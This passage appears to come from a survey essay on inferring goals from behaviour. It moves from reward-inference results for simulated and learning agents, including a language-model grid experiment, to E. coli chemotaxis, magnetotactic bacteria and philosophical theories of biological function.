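Moving the goal to the left would refute the last three pairs as they stand, but the observer could revise them to fit the agent's broader policy of pressing whichever button leads to the goal. The pair that minimises needs no revision, because minimising the negative of a reward always produces the same behaviour as maximising the reward itself. So watching the agent in more environments, which works well for Amin and Singh, does not necessarily help here.

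Choosing the wrong pair can be very harmful. A helper that accepted the second pair would try to keep the agent away from its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure such errors by regret, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the helper's policy earns. Using an earlier theorem, they show that whatever policy the helper adopts, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible regret under some possible reward.

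Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They then argue as follows:

1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The last three pairs in the table add very little to the policy. One adds an instruction to ignore the reward, and the others reward or penalise whatever the policy does. They are therefore among the simplest pairs available.
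3. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs. A sensible pair and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, as a conjecture supported by examples, that the sensible pair for a human being is probably more complicated than the trivial ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are rational, and they change their minds. A sensible pair would therefore contain a lot of information that is not in the policy.

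The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is written as a single character, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. "Among the simplest" also allows for a constant difference in length, which in a very small system could be as large as the whole program.

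The argument also treats behaviour as the only evidence. The shortest program that can find its way through thousands of mazes probably searches for a route to the goal, since a list of moves for every maze would be enormous. A trivial pair would put this same program inside a planner that ignores its official reward of zero. The planner would still contain the search and the goal, and someone who could read the code might find them. This reply works best for artificial agents, because it needs a readable program and a reason to think that the search maximises its score. It is much less useful for an organism whose chemistry no one has labelled.

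Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply to the problem by pointing out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be. They hope that a few simple normative assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

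### Simulated agents with biases

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that allows for several ways an agent might plan. It infers what the agent values and believes, how noisy its choices are, how steeply it discounts the future, and whether it foresees its own temptations. One of their invented agents, Beth, takes a long detour to the Vegetarian Cafe. If the noodle shop on her route is closed, the program allows for two explanations. Beth may be avoiding the donut shop because she knows she would give in, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed.

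When an agent chose donuts on two of three walks and the cafe on the other, 54% of 50 human judges agreed with the program that the agent preferred the cafe. The reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, could compare their results with a true reward because they simulated the agents. The agents moved through random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had a reward or a penalty, and their moves sometimes slipped sideways. The study used six kinds of agent: one optimal, two that discounted hyperbolically, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each also had a noisy version, which made 12 in all.

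Shah and colleagues then tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They gave each method 8,000 policies. One method also received the rewards for 7,000 of them, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Another received no information about the rewards. It started with a neural network trained to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Both methods assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar grids. The scores below give the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward.

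| Agent | Assumed optimal (network) | Assumed noisy (network) | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, no rewards known | Assumed near-optimal (exact planner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Gives in to temptation | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Gives in to temptation, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
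| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But for agents without noise, the exact planner did best even though it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy hurt performance more than learning about biases helped. They suggest that assuming optimality often worked because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is. A helper can then go there and stay, scoring highly while knowing little about the value of the other squares.

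Shah and colleagues also tried learning the planner and the rewards together without starting from an optimal agent. The inferred rewards were almost worthless, with an average score of 2.6%, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Yet this version best predicted the agents' moves after the walls had changed position. It predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. For the agent that gives in to temptation, the figures were 71.1% and 61.8%. The network probably learned to use the reward as a code in which high numbers no longer meant good squares. Choosing the method that best predicted moves would therefore have meant choosing one of the worst at inferring the agents' rewards.

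Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, also used tasks with known rewards to help infer the reward for a new task. They proved that as data accumulate, their method narrows the possible rewards to those equivalent to the true one, but it does not identify which of them is the true one.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used environments small enough for exact calculation, which avoided the inaccuracy of neural networks. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states could each have one of four reward values, giving 64 candidate rewards. The observer started with a probability for each candidate and updated these probabilities after watching up to 30 moves. Chan and colleagues scored the result by log loss, which is lower when the observer gives the true reward a higher probability.

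When the observer knew the agent's bias exactly, a biased agent was often more informative than a rational one. Every kind of bias tested, except a distorted perception of gains and losses, made the agent more informative at certain strengths. The best results came from an optimistic agent, which overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A perfectly rational agent may behave the same way under many different rewards. For example, it will always choose the better of two options, however small the difference. A noisy agent chooses the better option more reliably when the difference is large, so how often it makes mistakes helps the observer infer the size of the difference.

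Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. They varied how many steps ahead the driver planned:

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward | Share of possible reward obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

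Guessing at random among the four rewards would give a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the observer learned almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead. That driver always merged between two other cars. The more short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake when they valued speed highly, which revealed their preference. The last two columns, which come from a different inference method, show that the most accurate reward did not produce the best driving, although both were good.

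The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as merely noisy, the observer's estimate of the reward could end up worse than before it had seen any behavior. In one grid, a short-sighted agent went to the nearer of two rewards because it could not see the other. An observer that assumed noisy rationality would conclude that the farther reward was not much better. In many cases, however, an observer that knew the type of bias did better than this, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong.

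These results look much worse for a wrong model than Shah and colleagues' 96% and 97%, partly because the two papers use different measures. Shah and colleagues' score depends on finding the best square, while log loss heavily penalises confidence in the wrong reward. A wrong model can also fail badly on their score, as when assuming optimality gave only 7% for the noisy overconfident agent. A high score in one grid is weaker evidence of successful value learning than it looks, because the inferred reward may be wrong about everything except the best square.

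### Agents that learn

The simulated agents above compute their moves directly from a written reward. A trained network is a harder case because it may have learned to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded, as in the apricot example.

Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" to test whether an inferred reward still works when the environment changes. An ant trained to match an expert's behaviour failed completely. Fu and colleagues' method learns two functions, the reward itself and a potential like the one in the corridor, and then discards the potential. With the remaining reward, the ant learned a new way to crawl. The method provably recovers the true reward, up to a constant, only if each move has a single possible outcome and the reward depends on the state alone.

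Standard inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent has finished learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches an agent while it is still improving. They consider agents whose average loss from mistakes shrinks over time, and agents whose behaviour approaches that of a noisy optimal planner. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward and prove that none are possible for others.

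Arghal and colleagues doubt that the identifiability results apply to language models. Those results require an agent that maximises its reward perfectly in every new environment, and an observer who can design the environments. Arghal and colleagues did not infer a reward in their own experiments.

One of these experiments shows what could go wrong if someone inferred a reward from the model's behavior. The grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An observer who treated this as a noisy choice between the two routes would infer that the key was worth ln(0.673/0.327), or about 0.7 in units of the noise, although the prompt gave it no value. A helper that trusted this inferred reward would place keys along the model's route, even though the model reached the goal slightly less often with the key present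 (71.4% of runs) than in matching grids without it (75.5%).

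## E. coli swimming toward food

*E. coli*, the bacterium in Wentworth's test, has no written reward function to check an inferred goal against, but biologists can trace step by step how it steers.

### How a cell climbs a gradient

A swimming cell alternates between runs and tumbles. During a run, its flagella, the long filaments that drive it, all rotate counterclockwise in a bundle and push it forward in a roughly straight line. When motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles and ends up facing a new, largely random direction. Runs last about a second. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) found that a typical cell swam at 23 micrometres a second and spent 89% of its time running. If runs last one second, each tumble lasts about an eighth of a second.

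Chemotaxis is movement up or down a chemical gradient, and an attractant is a chemical that cells move towards. As Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, explains, a bacterium is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends before random jostling turns it round. Instead it compares the present with the recent past, and tumbles later if the concentration has been rising. Colin, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, describe the machinery:

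1. Attractant molecules bind to receptors in the cell's membrane. The two main receptors are Tar, which is most sensitive to the amino acid aspartate, and Tsr, which is most sensitive to serine.
2. Binding makes CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors, less active.
3. CheA normally attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which drifts to the motors and makes them reverse. With less active CheA there is less of this signal, so the run continues. Another enzyme quickly removes the phosphate, which keeps the signal up to date.
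4. Meanwhile, two slower enzymes change the receptors themselves. CheR adds methyl groups, which raise CheA's activity, and CheB removes them.

CheR works mainly on inactive receptors and CheB on active ones. In a simplified model, the methylation level m therefore rises whenever CheA's activity a is below its resting level a₀:

m′ = k(a₀ − a).

Suppose also that activity rises by α for each unit of methylation and falls by β for each unit of ln c, where c is the attractant concentration. If c suddenly jumps, activity drops, and methylation then builds up until activity is back at exactly a₀, whatever the new concentration. This is integral feedback, as in the imaginary-spring controller, with m storing the accumulated error. If ln c instead rises at a steady rate s, activity settles at

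a = a₀ − βs/(αk).

The signal to the motors therefore reflects how fast the concentration is changing in relative terms, not how high it is. The methylation level lags behind the concentration by about 1/(αk) seconds, and this lag is the cell's memory. Mattingly and colleagues exposed 442 cells, stuck to glass, to small steps in concentration and measured a typical lag of 9.9 seconds. *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms* (Tomasik, 2017) quotes a popular description that puts the memory at about four seconds, with the cell comparing the last second with the three before it. The memory fades gradually, though, and 37% of the response to a step remains after 9.9 seconds.

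This part of the cell is a thermostat for CheA's activity, but that doesn't explain the swimming. If the cell's goal were to keep the activity at a₀, it would do best to stay where the concentration is constant. If its goal were low activity, swimming up the gradient would help, but the cell's own methylation would raise the activity again within seconds.

### Six candidate goals

One can say that the cell is after low receptor activity (strictly, low activity of the CheA attached to its receptors), a high concentration of attractant, uptake of nutrients, growth, the spread of its population, or descendants. In favourable surroundings each of these leads to the next, so all six predict that the cell swims towards sugar. To tell two of them apart, an observer has to break the chain somewhere between them. Five breaks are enough for all fifteen pairs:

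| Break the chain between | by | What the goals then recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Receptor activity and attractant | lowering receptor activity where there is no attractant | Only the goal of low activity favours going there |
| Attractant and uptake | offering an attractant that the cell cannot consume | Only low activity and attractant favour approaching |
| Uptake and growth | offering a nutrient that slows growth | Low activity, attractant and uptake favour approaching; growth, spread and descendants do not |
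| Growth and spread | making food plentiful everywhere | Growth gives no reason to move outwards; spread and descendants do |
| Spread and descendants | using a patch so small that slow spreaders leave more descendants | Spread favours moving fast; descendants favour moving slowly |

The first break raises the same difficulty as the thermostat under its bag of ice. A cell that swam towards a false signal might want the signal, or it might want attractant and mistake the signal for it. Mutants without a receptor pose the reverse problem, because they ignore a chemical that is present and may either not want it or not detect it. *E. coli* can sense serine through two receptors, Tsr and Tar, but both act on CheA, and the cell has no separate way to detect that the signal from CheA is wrong.

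### Attractants without food value

The second break has a long history. To measure attraction, an experimenter dips a thin tube of the test chemical into a suspension of bacteria and later counts the cells inside by letting them grow into colonies. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise, meaning that it cannot break them down for energy or material. As *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* recounts, Adler also found that:

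- some chemicals that the cells metabolise extensively do not attract them;
- cells still respond to an attractant when another food is present;
- attractants compete with one another if they have similar structures, but not otherwise;
- some mutants do not swim towards certain attractants, though they can still metabolise them.

Together these results indicate that the cell responds to whatever fits its receptors, whether or not it is food. Mattingly and colleagues relied on this when they measured how fast cells climb gradients of α-methyl-aspartate, a chemical relative of aspartate that *E. coli* cannot use as food.

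*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* calls Adler's case only "seemingly compelling". One reason for caution is that *E. coli* also monitors two indicators of its own energy supply, partly through Tsr, as *Negative chemotaxis of Ligilactobacillus agilis BKN88 against gut-derived substances* notes. Some of its steering therefore depends on how well it is feeding. Adler's results rule out nutrient uptake as a general description of what the cell pursues, but they don't show that feeding has no influence.

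Nutrition may still explain why the receptors have the preferences they do. Yang, Pollard and colleagues tested this with all twenty standard amino acids in *Relation between chemotaxis and consumption of amino acids in bacteria* (2015). They used fluorescent labels to measure how each amino acid affected the signalling pathway, and separately recorded which ones disappeared as cells grew on an equal mixture. Seven amino acids were strong attractants, and the cells consumed seven efficiently. Six were on both lists, whereas two random lists of seven would share two or three. The cells also tended to consume the strongest attractants first. The exceptions were glutamine, which they consumed but did not follow, and asparagine, which they followed but consumed only without oxygen.

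*Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, consumed much the same amino acids as *E. coli* but was attracted to 18 of the 20, with no visible relation to what it consumed. It strongly favoured leucine, which it did not metabolise in the experiment and which repels *E. coli*. Yang and colleagues suggest that it follows amino acids as signs of something else, such as a plant root.

Even *E. coli* does not always grow well on what it consumes. Keegstra, Carrara and Stocker (2022), in *The ecological roles of bacterial chemotaxis*, compared data from the 1970s and found no clear relation between how fast cells grow on a sugar and how sensitive they are to it. Aspartate and serine attract cells more than any sugar, although cells grow poorly on either alone. Serine can also slow growth. Yang and colleagues found that it attracts cells at below 10 micromolar, but that adding 1 millimolar, at least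 a hundred times as much, slows their growth. Cells do not usually swim into such concentrations, because the serine receptor, Tsr, stops adapting properly and chemotaxis fails. An observer who assumed that cells seek growth would mistake this limit of the receptor for prudence.

Researchers are also still finding new attractants. Shah, Xu and Sourjik (2025), in *Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides*, added a class of DNA components to the chemicals *E. coli* is known to sense. So nobody yet knows the cell's complete policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann assumed the observer knew.

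### Leaving while there is plenty

If chemotaxis were a search for food, well-fed cells should have no use for it. In *Chemotaxis as a navigation strategy to boost range expansion*, Cremer, Honda and colleagues (2019) put *E. coli* at the centre of plates of soft agar, a gel loose enough to swim through. They supplied plenty of glycerol, a food that is not an attractant, and added a little aspartate to some plates.

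With aspartate, the edge of the colony advanced at about 3.2 millimetres an hour, roughly twice as fast as without it. Cells at the edge consumed the aspartate around them, creating a gradient that they swam up into new territory. Some fell behind at random and multiplied there. Mutants without Tar could still eat the aspartate but gained nothing from it, so the benefit came from steering rather than extra nutrition. According to Keegstra and colleagues, serine or aspartate speeds up growth by only 10–20% in a flask of glucose medium, but more than doubles the speed of colonisation. The advantage also required a low concentration of aspartate, the opposite of what we would expect if the cells were seeking food.

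These results fit a goal of spreading the population better than a goal of growth. Cremer and colleagues write of a population with the "foresight" to take new territory before food runs out, but the mechanism does not respond to territory. If an experimenter made a gradient of aspartate that pointed back into the crowded centre, the rule for tumbling implies that cells would follow it there. The spread also depends on the cells consuming their attractant, because this creates the gradient they follow.

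Finally, spreading faster does not always leave more descendants. Keegstra and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers repeatedly let *E. coli* fill a plate, then started the next plate with cells taken at one of five distances from the centre. After 50 rounds, or about 600 generations, two of the five lines spread more slowly than their ancestor, two spread faster and one spread at the same speed. The best speed depends on the size of the habitat, and in a small one the fastest spreaders lose to slower ones. Selection changed the speed over hundreds of generations, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a cell senses the size of its plate and slows down.

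Other experiments show that cells make swimming machinery even when doing so leaves them with fewer descendants. In a well-stirred flask, where there are no gradients to follow, mutants that could not swim outcompeted normal cells on every food tested. When the researchers added beads that slowly released amino acids, normal cells won on poor food, but the mutants still won on food that allowed growth rates above about 0.6 an hour. *E. coli* makes less of its swimming machinery on better food, so it adjusts in the right direction. Keegstra and colleagues suggest that the machinery it still makes may be useful in natural conditions that the flask leaves out.

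### What is the swimming optimal for?

Researchers who ask whether chemotaxis is optimal usually begin by choosing a goal. *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026) assumes that cells move to maximise their intake of attractant. *Adaptation and Optimal Chemotactic Strategy for E. Coli* (1997) defines the optimal strategy as the one with the highest expected speed up a constant gradient. In *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise*, Clark and Grant object that a cell must also stay near the peak once it gets there. No single response is best for both climbing and staying, and they found that a compromise between the two fits the measured responses of individual motors.

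Celani and Vergassola (2010), in *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response*, propose a different goal. They argue that the observed response is the maximin strategy, the one that guarantees the highest minimum uptake across all possible patterns of attractant. On their account, methylation evolved to cope with surroundings that vary in space and time, not mainly to keep the receptors working over a wide range of concentrations.

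An invented example shows why this goal is hard to confirm from behaviour. Suppose that a cell can respond in two ways, with these uptakes:

| | Steady gradient | Shifting gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 10 | 1 |
| Response B | 6 | 4 |

A maximin cell uses B, because its worst result is 4 instead of 1. But a cell that maximises its average uptake also uses B if it meets steady gradients less than three sevenths of the time. An observer who sees B can therefore attribute to the cell either caution or an expectation about how often gradients are steady. To tell which is right, the observer would have to know how often the ancestors of *E. coli* met each kind of gradient, and whether the response changes in a lineage that meets other kinds. *Optimal Chemotactic Responses in Stochastic Environments* (2015) shows that many responses are sensible in changing surroundings, including the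 usual one, cells that tumble more at high concentrations, and "speculators" that tumble more when the concentration is above its long-term average. Speculators tend to run past any peak lower than the one they just left.

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, object to goals stated as amounts of a substance, because no organism collects as much of anything as it can. They suggest a reward equal to the rate at which the logarithm of the concentration changes along the path, which is close to what CheA's activity tracks. This reward behaves like the potentials in the three-cell corridor. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total depends only on the starting and final concentrations, so going from 1 to 10 micromolar gives a reward of ln 10, or about 2.3, by any route. A cell with this goal would have no reason to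 hurry. To explain why it climbs the gradient with any speed, an observer has to add a discount factor or a deadline, and the choice affects how much reward the cell seems to lose by taking a detour.

*Inferring the Chemotaxis Distortion Function from Cellular Decision Strategies* (2025) starts from a cell's decisions and infers a cost function, which measures how bad different errors are for the cell. As with Kalman's controllers, a cost function that fits these decisions need not be the cell's goal.

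### How well does it do with what it knows?

If a cell pursues a goal, its failures should come from what it cannot know or do. Mattingly and colleagues tested this for the goal of climbing gradients. They derived the highest speed that a run-and-tumble swimmer can reach with a given amount of information about whether the concentration is rising:

(climbing speed)/(swimming speed) ≤ F × √(ln 2 × I / 12D).

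I is the information in bits per second, and D is how quickly random jostling turns the cell. F depends on how often and how thoroughly the cell tumbles, and was 0.53 for a typical cell.

The cells received very little information about the gradient. Where the attractant rises by about 10% per millimetre, a one-second run straight up the gradient changes the concentration by only 0.2%. Based on the measured gain, that shifts CheA's activity by less than a twentieth of its normal random fluctuation. In gradients about twice as steep, cells received roughly 0.01 bits a second, whereas they would need about one bit a second to know before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. With so little information, the formula limits them to climbing at 6% of their swimming speed. They climbed at about 4%, and over all the gradients tested they reached 66% of the limit.

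That makes "climb as fast as the available information allows" a fairly good but inexact description. The best swimmer in open liquid would also tumble less often than a typical cell. Mattingly and colleagues point out that frequent tumbling may be better in a gel, where cells have to escape traps, so the apparent error may again reflect the environment.

*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Physics* in 2026) found that the cells use only a small share of the information available from arriving attractant molecules. Since the 1970s, many biophysicists had thought that bacteria sense about as well as physics allows, given that these molecules arrive at random. The study calculated how much information the arrivals contain and compared it with how much reaches CheA. In shallow gradients, the cells captured at most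 about 1.4% of it. The share rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient, mainly because even a poor sensor does well there. Most of the loss came from noise inside the cell. Endres reports that in simulations, an ideal cell that used every arriving molecule climbed the gradient a few times as fast.

Whether *E. coli* is good at pursuing this goal therefore depends on what counts as one of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues used an ability-adjusted measure for language models. Random swimming produces no net climb, so on this measure a cell scores 0.66 if its abilities include only the information that reaches CheA, and less than 0.5 if they include all the information that arrives at its surface.

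*Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) suggests that the low efficiency may reflect an evolved balance between robustness, simplicity and function. This makes the cell look rational, just as a penalty for switching did for the thermostat's dead band, but some of the cell's penalties can be measured separately. Keegstra and colleagues estimate that chemotactic signalling uses roughly 1,000 to 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, per second. A cell that divides every hour uses about ten million a second, so saving energy on sensing would gain it very little. A starving cell uses only about 10,000 a second to stay alive, so the saving could matter a great deal. Endres also suggests that noise itself may be useful, because occasional very long runs help cells find scattered patches of food.

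### Mistaken or satisfied?

A cell that swims towards α-methyl-aspartate may want food and mistake this chemical for it, or it may want whatever excites its receptors, in which case it is getting what it wants. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, favours the first kind of description. On this view, bacteria value and interact with their surroundings to meet "existential goals", the most basic of which are survival, growth and reproduction, so pursuing a useless chemical would be an error.

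One sign of an error is that a system corrects it when it gets the chance. Yang and colleagues regard the set of amino acids that attract *E. coli* as hardwired. The relative appeal of these amino acids shifts as the cell makes more of one receptor and less of another, but nothing suggests that a cell learns to avoid an attractant because it got no food from it. The false belief attributed to the cell, like the one attributed to the blue-minimizing robot's loop, apparently goes uncorrected.

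The cell can also be interpreted as making no mistake in its usual surroundings, because a chemical that is worthless as food can still guide it to food. Keegstra and colleagues mention that *Bacillus subtilis* swims towards ethanol at concentrations that harm its growth, perhaps because ethanol leads to microbes that it preys on. To call the attraction a mistake in the laboratory, we have to say what the response is for, and some theories define that purpose by the history of selection.

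What a helper should do depends on which answer is right. If the cell wants food, the helper should replace the α-methyl-aspartate with sugar, even if sugar attracts the cell less. If the cell wants attractant, the helper could fill the dish with α-methyl-aspartate, but within a minute or so the cell would adapt and tumble roughly as often as before. To keep the cell's receptors signaling an improvement, the helper would have to keep raising the concentration. Suppose the helper starts with serine at 1 micromolar and raises the concentration by 1% a second, about the rate a cell experiences when it swims straight up the steepest gradient in the 2021 experiments. After eleven and a half minutes the concentration reaches 1 millimolar, where serine slows growth and chemotaxis fails.

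The most defensible way to help the bacterium would be to serve several of the candidate goals at once, such as by supplying a moderate amount of an amino acid that both attracts and feeds it. If no such option exists, the helper still has to choose among the goals.

### Bubbles in boiling water

In an online discussion of whether *E. coli* is an agent, one sceptic conjectured that bacteria climbing a sugar gradient are not qualitatively different from vapour bubbles "maximizing their volume" in a pot of boiling water. A bubble expands as it rises because the pressure on it falls. One can fit a utility function to this expansion as easily as to a bacterium's path.

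A first reply is to change the environment and see whether the behavior still serves the supposed goal. Before a pot boils fully, bubbles form on the hot base, rise into cooler water and collapse. A bubble that sought volume would stay at the bottom, but buoyancy carries it up. By contrast, when an experimenter reverses a gradient of attractant, the bacteria turn round and climb it. This is evidence that their goal is to find attractant, but not that it is to find food, since they would do the same for α-methyl-aspartate, which they can't metabolize.

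A bacterium also differs from a bubble in that it moves under its own power, whereas the surrounding water pushes the bubble up. The gradient affects the cell only through receptors and a memory that researchers can remove or alter. A mutant without the Tar receptor swims just as well but no longer climbs a gradient of aspartate. A bubble has no comparable part that could be removed to stop it "seeking" volume while still letting it rise normally.

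Finally, the same goal description can cover bacteria with different mechanisms. In *E. coli*, attractant lowers CheA's activity, and phosphorylated CheY makes the motors turn clockwise. Both effects are reversed in *Bacillus subtilis*, where attractant raises CheA's activity and phosphorylated CheY makes the motors turn counterclockwise. Someone who knows that both species swim up gradients of certain amino acids can predict where they will gather without knowing these details. For bubbles, buoyancy already gives a short explanation that covers every case, including bubbles that collapse.

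These replies separate bacteria from bubbles, but not from thermostats, which also have a removable sensor and work by different mechanisms. Dennett, in a passage that Tomasik quotes, considers an amoeba that always heads for the nutrient-rich end of a dish and asks whether it is seeking or just "seeking". He thinks we needn't answer, because we can predict its behavior by treating it as an intentional system either way. For *E. coli*, such predictions are right only if we say it seeks attractant. An observer who says it seeks food will wrongly predict its response to α-methyl-aspartate, and to glycerol, which feeds the cell but does not attract it.

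## Bacteria that follow magnetic fields, and theories of biological purpose

*E. coli* can swim towards a chemical it cannot use. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the response is for. Philosophers have argued about such questions since the 1980s, often using the example of a bacterium that follows magnetic fields.

According to *Magnetotactic bacteria and magnetofossils*, Salvatore Bellini discovered these bacteria in 1963 and Richard Blakemore rediscovered them independently in 1974. Blakemore's 1975 paper made them widely known. Each cell contains a chain of tiny magnetic crystals. Earth's magnetic field turns the chain, and the cell with it, like a compass needle, and the cell's flagella drive it along the field line. In the Northern Hemisphere, field lines slope down into the ground towards the north. Kirschvink explains in *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* (1980) that cells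 stirred up from the mud swim north, and therefore down, back to the oxygen-poor layer where they live. In the Southern Hemisphere the slope is reversed, and most cells swim south, which also takes them down. The usual explanation for the magnetic chain is that searching along a line is quicker than searching in three dimensions.

### The bar magnet

If someone holds a bar magnet, south pole down, over a northern pond, the field under the magnet points up. A bacterium that follows the field then swims into oxygen-rich surface water, which can kill it. Fred Dretske used this case in 1986 to ask how a physical state can misrepresent anything. As *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* recounts, he added that even without a magnet, a southern bacterium moved to the Northern Hemisphere will follow the field to its death.

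Smoke is a sign of fire only when there is a fire, so signs of this kind cannot be false. Dretske proposed that a state can also mean whatever it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it, as the philosopher Edward Feser summarises in a 2010 blog post. If the bacterium's compass has the function of indicating where there is little oxygen, it is wrong when a magnet misdirects the cell. But one can just as well say that its function is to indicate the direction of the field, in which case it worked perfectly even though it led the cell the wrong way.

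Dretske concluded that nothing in such a simple cell favours one description over the other. He thought an organism can misrepresent something only if it has several ways of detecting it and can learn new ones. Dennett's enriched thermostat met a similar requirement, but an ordinary thermostat with ice on its sensor did not.

### What uses the signal, and what causes it

Ruth Millikan answers by looking at what uses the signal, which is the cell's swimming machinery. When swimming along the compass line helped the cell's ancestors, it was because there was less oxygen in that direction. The signal therefore means that there is less oxygen that way, which is false under the bar magnet. DeLancey's *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* summarises the result as a compass that directs cells away from oxygen, not towards north. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the general rule that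 a representation has the biological function of guiding behaviour in ways that suit certain conditions, and that those conditions are its content.

Millikan also holds that such a signal both describes the world and directs action. A single state of the cell means both "there is less oxygen that way" and "go that way." If she is right, the cell does not have separate beliefs and goals for an observer to infer.

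Karen Neander looks instead at what the detector responds to. Selection favoured the chain of crystals because of how it responds to the magnetic field. Oxygen has no effect on which way the chain points. On this view the signal is about the field, so it is correct under the bar magnet. It would be wrong only if the detector malfunctioned, for example if a defect made the chain point across the field.

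Both answers have problems. Neander's fits the way biologists study sense organs, by finding out which stimuli they respond to, but it implies that a cell can follow its compass to its death without any error. Millikan's explains why that death looks like a failure, but it implies that the compass signals something it cannot detect. On Millikan's view, it is also hard to say how much the signal's message includes. Swimming down helped the cell's ancestors only if the deeper water also contained food and no poison, so the signal might equally mean that water in that direction is safe, low in oxygen and rich in food.

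Jerry Fodor raised a more general objection in 1990, that a history of selection does not settle what an organism's internal state represents. His example was a frog that snaps at flies. Nearly all the small dark moving dots in the frog's evolutionary past were flies, so selection would have favoured the same frogs whether we describe them as catching flies or as catching dots. The bacterium raises the same problem, because north, down and less oxygen all lay in the same direction. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, by Marc Artiga, cites more than a dozen attempts to answer Fodor and reports a consensus that none is convincing.

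### Setting the compass against the oxygen

Experiments can answer part of this objection, because selection depends on what caused some cells to do better than others. Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026), in *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, grew *Magnetospirillum gryphiswaldense* in tubes with the most oxygen at the top. Coils around the tubes produced a field like that of the Northern or Southern Hemisphere. After about ten generations, most cells had the polarity that suited their tube. In air, they swam in the direction along the field that would have taken them down the tube. Where the coils cancelled Earth's field, north-seeking and south-seeking cells were about equally common.

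When north and low oxygen lay in opposite directions, the cultures ended up swimming toward low oxygen. This is good evidence that heading north was never what made the compass useful. The experiment did not separate low oxygen from depth, because the water with the least oxygen was still at the bottom. Supplying oxygen from below could separate them.

Millikan and Neander can agree that responding to the magnetic field led cells to less oxygen, and that the cells that got there left more descendants. They disagree about which part of that history the signal is about, and no experiment on the bacteria would show who is right.

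Selection among cells could be enough to explain how the cultures changed. If a culture starts with equal numbers of each polarity and the matching cells leave 34% more descendants in each generation, they will make up about 95% of the culture after ten generations. But Weigel and Pfeiffer note that the mechanism is poorly understood and that individual cells may have a switch that sets their polarity. If a cell reversed its polarity after its compass had led it to the wrong oxygen level, it would be correcting an error, which *E. coli* does not seem to do when an attractant turns out to be useless as food.

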